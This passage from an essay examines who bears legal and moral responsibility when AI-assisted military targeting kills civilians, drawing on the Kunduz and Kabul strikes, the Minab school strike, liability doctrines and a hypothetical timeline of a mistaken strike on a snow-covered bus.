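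The doctrine is hard to apply to the bus case because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and software can't commit one. If the analyst honestly believed the label, there was probably no crime for the commander to prevent. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* adds the doctrine of innocent agency. If a woman gets a ten-year-old to give her husband poisoned sugar, the law treats her as the killer. A court could treat a commander who used an autonomous weapon to massacre prisoners in the same way. That would cover deliberate misuse but not the bus case, because nobody intended to kill the people in the bus.

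A better reply is to judge the decision to rely on the system, since a person controlled that decision. Danks says that in Western armed forces, whoever deploys an autonomous weapon will be responsible if something goes wrong. How much fault a court would require is less settled. Kumar (2026), who works for Human Rights Watch, explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. International tribunals have also convicted people for recklessness, which means knowingly taking a high and unjustifiable risk. Kumar acknowledges that not all scholars agree that recklessness is enough.

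Neglect of duty is easier to prove than intent to harm civilians. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) points to Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, which requires proof that a person had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but no proof of such intent. An officer who had a duty to read the test report and never opened it could be guilty for not knowing what it said.

In Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo argues that failing to configure a targeting platform to use recent data would itself violate the duty to take precautions. On this view, whoever set the age limit for satellite images made a targeting decision, perhaps months before anyone chose a target. A gross failure to verify a target can also be evidence of recklessness.

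This reply is fair only if the person could have learned the system's limits. An officer who received a 600-page report an hour before the operation could not have learned them in time, so the fault lies with whoever sent it so late.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high rank accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. That person would be responsible even without knowing of any fault. Because the person volunteers, the proposal weakens Sparrow's objection to punishing officers for what they could not control. It might also encourage scrutiny, since a general who has to sign will probably ask for the test results first. But if nobody could have prevented a death, punishing the volunteer gives the family someone to blame without explaining why the death happened. In other cases, it may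 distract from a junior officer's real mistake.

Developers have some moral responsibility too. Ringquist and Thompson adapt the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit people on one track or another, and argue that someone who designs the model that steers the trolley surely still bears responsibility for whom it kills. Legal liability is narrower. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over defective designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

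Suppliers may also limit what they answer for. After the Minab strike, Palantir disclaimed responsibility for "identifying intelligence deficiencies" as well as for the data itself, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. This is reasonable only if the customer's staff know which checks they have to do themselves. Stricter liability would give suppliers a reason to test more carefully. It could also lead them to keep quiet about faults, so it should penalise concealment more heavily than error.

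A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is guilty. Human Rights Watch notes that a government that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must investigate possible crimes by its forces. State responsibility therefore suits failures in which 12 people each made a small mistake. It also covers knowledge that no single person had. Kumar cites commentators who argue that the duty to gather information before an attack can extend to the highest levels of command, because a general can order new satellite images when a lieutenant can't.

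Even so, a state owes compensation only if there was a violation. If the force took every feasible precaution before it hit the bus, the law of war does not require it to pay the families. The United States often makes voluntary payments in such cases without admitting wrongdoing. When a state does pay, the money comes from taxpayers, so the officers involved may have little reason to change anything.

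A treaty could give states clearer duties. The Geneva talks started two years of work on an instrument about autonomous weapons, but the instrument's legal status is still undecided, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A treaty might not cover the strike on the bus, because a person approved that strike.

### What happened after Kunduz and Kabul

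Human targeting often falls short of the standard these arguments set for machines. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a government compound a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized.

According to the US military's investigation, the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing and without the no-strike list loaded. The plane then left its planned orbit to avoid a possible missile. From there, its targeting system pointed to an open field, so the crew chose the nearest large building that roughly fitted the description. When the plane came closer again, the system pointed to the correct compound, but the crew kept relying on the description. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters,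 where nobody noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on the no-strike list, a comparison that software could have made almost instantly.

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The measures ranged from counselling and retraining to removal from command, and nobody faced criminal charges. Kumar reports that the military admitted that some of those involved had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not call the attack a war crime, saying that the term is typically reserved for intentional acts.

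On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American drone operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they thought the driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers in his car held water. The drone's missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family. The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published evidence of it.

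The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law. Video had shown a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. In December the Pentagon said it would not punish anyone.

According to the official account, ten people died in Kabul even though everyone involved acted honestly and lawfully. This accountability gap arose from a decision that people made by watching a video feed. Soldiers are seldom held to account, which matters for any commander who rejects AI because "a soldier can be held to account".

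A military that chooses not to hold someone to account could still have done so. After the Kabul strike, investigators could ask the people involved what they had believed and why, and a different secretary of defence could have disciplined them on the same evidence. Nobody can question a classifier in this way. Tests may show which features of an image affected its label, but only if someone saved a copy of the classifier.

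### Whether fewer deaths should decide the matter

One response is that civilians care most about staying alive, so if a process that uses AI kills fewer of them than one that doesn't, a force should use it, regardless of who is responsible for the remaining deaths. Pfaff and colleagues accept much of this. They say there are good ethical reasons to use a system that performs at least as well as a human-only process, even though it will cause some harm. From the exercises they watched, they judged the system's error rate to be comparable to that of human targeteers, if not lower.

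They add two conditions. First, the reduction in harm must be demonstrable. It is not enough to speculate that a deadlier system will end the war sooner, an argument that people also made for bombing cities in the Second World War. Second, the process must be fair. Suppose that people working without AI would kill 100 civilians in a campaign, 80 of them in vehicles and 20 in schools and clinics. With AI, 30 would die in vehicles and 30 in schools and clinics. The total would fall to 60, but people in schools and clinics would be in more danger than without AI.

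Pfaff and colleagues define a fair change as one that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any change, because software and people make different mistakes and so kill different individuals. They also suggest a more workable version, that the risk should fall evenly across protected groups. The process in the example fails that test, but going back to the old one would cause 40 more deaths. The force should instead use AI for vehicles and leave buildings to people, which would reduce total deaths to 50.

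Sparrow objects that victims are owed more than good odds. He argues that valuing people's lives requires at least that someone accept responsibility for taking them, and that killing without this treats enemies like vermin. Grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and the reasons for it. *Autonomous Killer Drones* reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler principle, that only those capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices. A decision-support system can satisfy that principle, but only if the person who approves the target actually makes the choice.

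The two sides are partly talking about different moments. Before a campaign, anyone living near the front has good reason to prefer the process that is less likely to kill them. Afterwards, the relatives of the dead still have a claim to an explanation, and a low overall death toll does not explain why a particular person was killed. A force can usually meet both demands, because it can keep records and investigate deaths while using the safer process. If it had to choose, 40 lives seem too many to give up to have someone to blame. But a force that doesn't investigate its strikes cannot know that it has saved 40 lives, so even those who care only about the totals need somebody to answer for individual deaths.

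### Records of who knew what

The USS Vincennes case shows how records can settle whether a crew or its machine was wrong. Kahn and colleagues blame the crew for rejecting a correct machine, but Pfaff and colleagues say the machine registered the airliner as a fighter and the crew wrongly trusted it. The data recorded by the ship's Aegis system favour Kahn and colleagues' account. The US Navy's investigators found that the data showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew had reported that it was descending.

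In Amnesty International's *USA/Iran*, the organisation asks investigators of the Minab strike to examine how AI may have been used in gathering intelligence, choosing targets and taking precautions. Performance logs would show what the system put on the screen and what the users did with it. To assign responsibility, an investigator must also find out what those users and their superiors had been told beforehand. That requires:

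- each test report, coverage table and warning, with the names of those who received it and the date
- the order that allowed the system's use, the advice behind it, and the reasons for rejecting any of that advice
- every change to thresholds, data sources and age limits, and who made it
- reports of earlier mistakes, and who read them
- the supplier's list of known faults, and when it told the customer about each one
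- the other checks available at the time of the strike, such as a free drone
- images, messages and residents' accounts from afterwards, saved before anyone updates the software

Bo suggests blockchain audit trails, which make later changes easy to detect. A copy held by an office outside the chain of command would serve much the same purpose with simpler technology. These records are sensitive, and officers may write less candidly if they expect an investigator to read their notes. A force can reduce that problem by treating an honest report of a mistake more leniently than a missing report.

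For the strike on the bus, the records might contain the following:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 November | The supplier sends the programme office a coverage table with no buses in winter farmland. |
| 10 November | The programme office sends the headquarters a one-page summary without the table. |
| 2 December | Night-shift analysts report that the model has labelled two snow-covered buses as launchers. |
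| 4 December | The data officer recommends a second drone pass for every launcher label in snow. The deputy commander refuses in writing, because it would slow operations. |
| 12 January, 6:41 | An analyst on a first shift at the headquarters views one image for 40 seconds and confirms the label. The screen shows no warning. |
| 12 January, 6:43 | The duty officer approves the strike. A drone is free, 12 minutes away. |

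The analyst followed the checklist and had no way of knowing about the buses. The duty officer may not have known either, and an investigator would need to check whether the December report was in the shift's handover notes. The supplier disclosed the gap in its data, so a claim that it hid the danger would fail. Whoever cut the table from the summary has to explain why.

The deputy commander bears the most responsibility. He knew the model had made this exact mistake twice, and he rejected a check that would have taken a few minutes. A tribunal might call that reckless, or only negligent if he had good reason to think launchers were about to fire on his troops. Since a drone was available, the state would find it hard to argue that its forces had done everything feasible, and it would probably owe the families reparation.

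Without the entries from November and December, the same strike looks like an accident in which everyone acted properly. Some accountability gaps probably result from missing records, and better record-keeping would close them.

There would still be cases in which nobody deserved punishment. One example would be if the testers had included plenty of snow-covered buses, nobody had reported an error, and the analyst had used the available drone but found the windows hidden under a tarpaulin. The state could still tell the families which officer approved the strike, what that officer believed and why that belief was wrong, and it could pay them without waiting for a court order.
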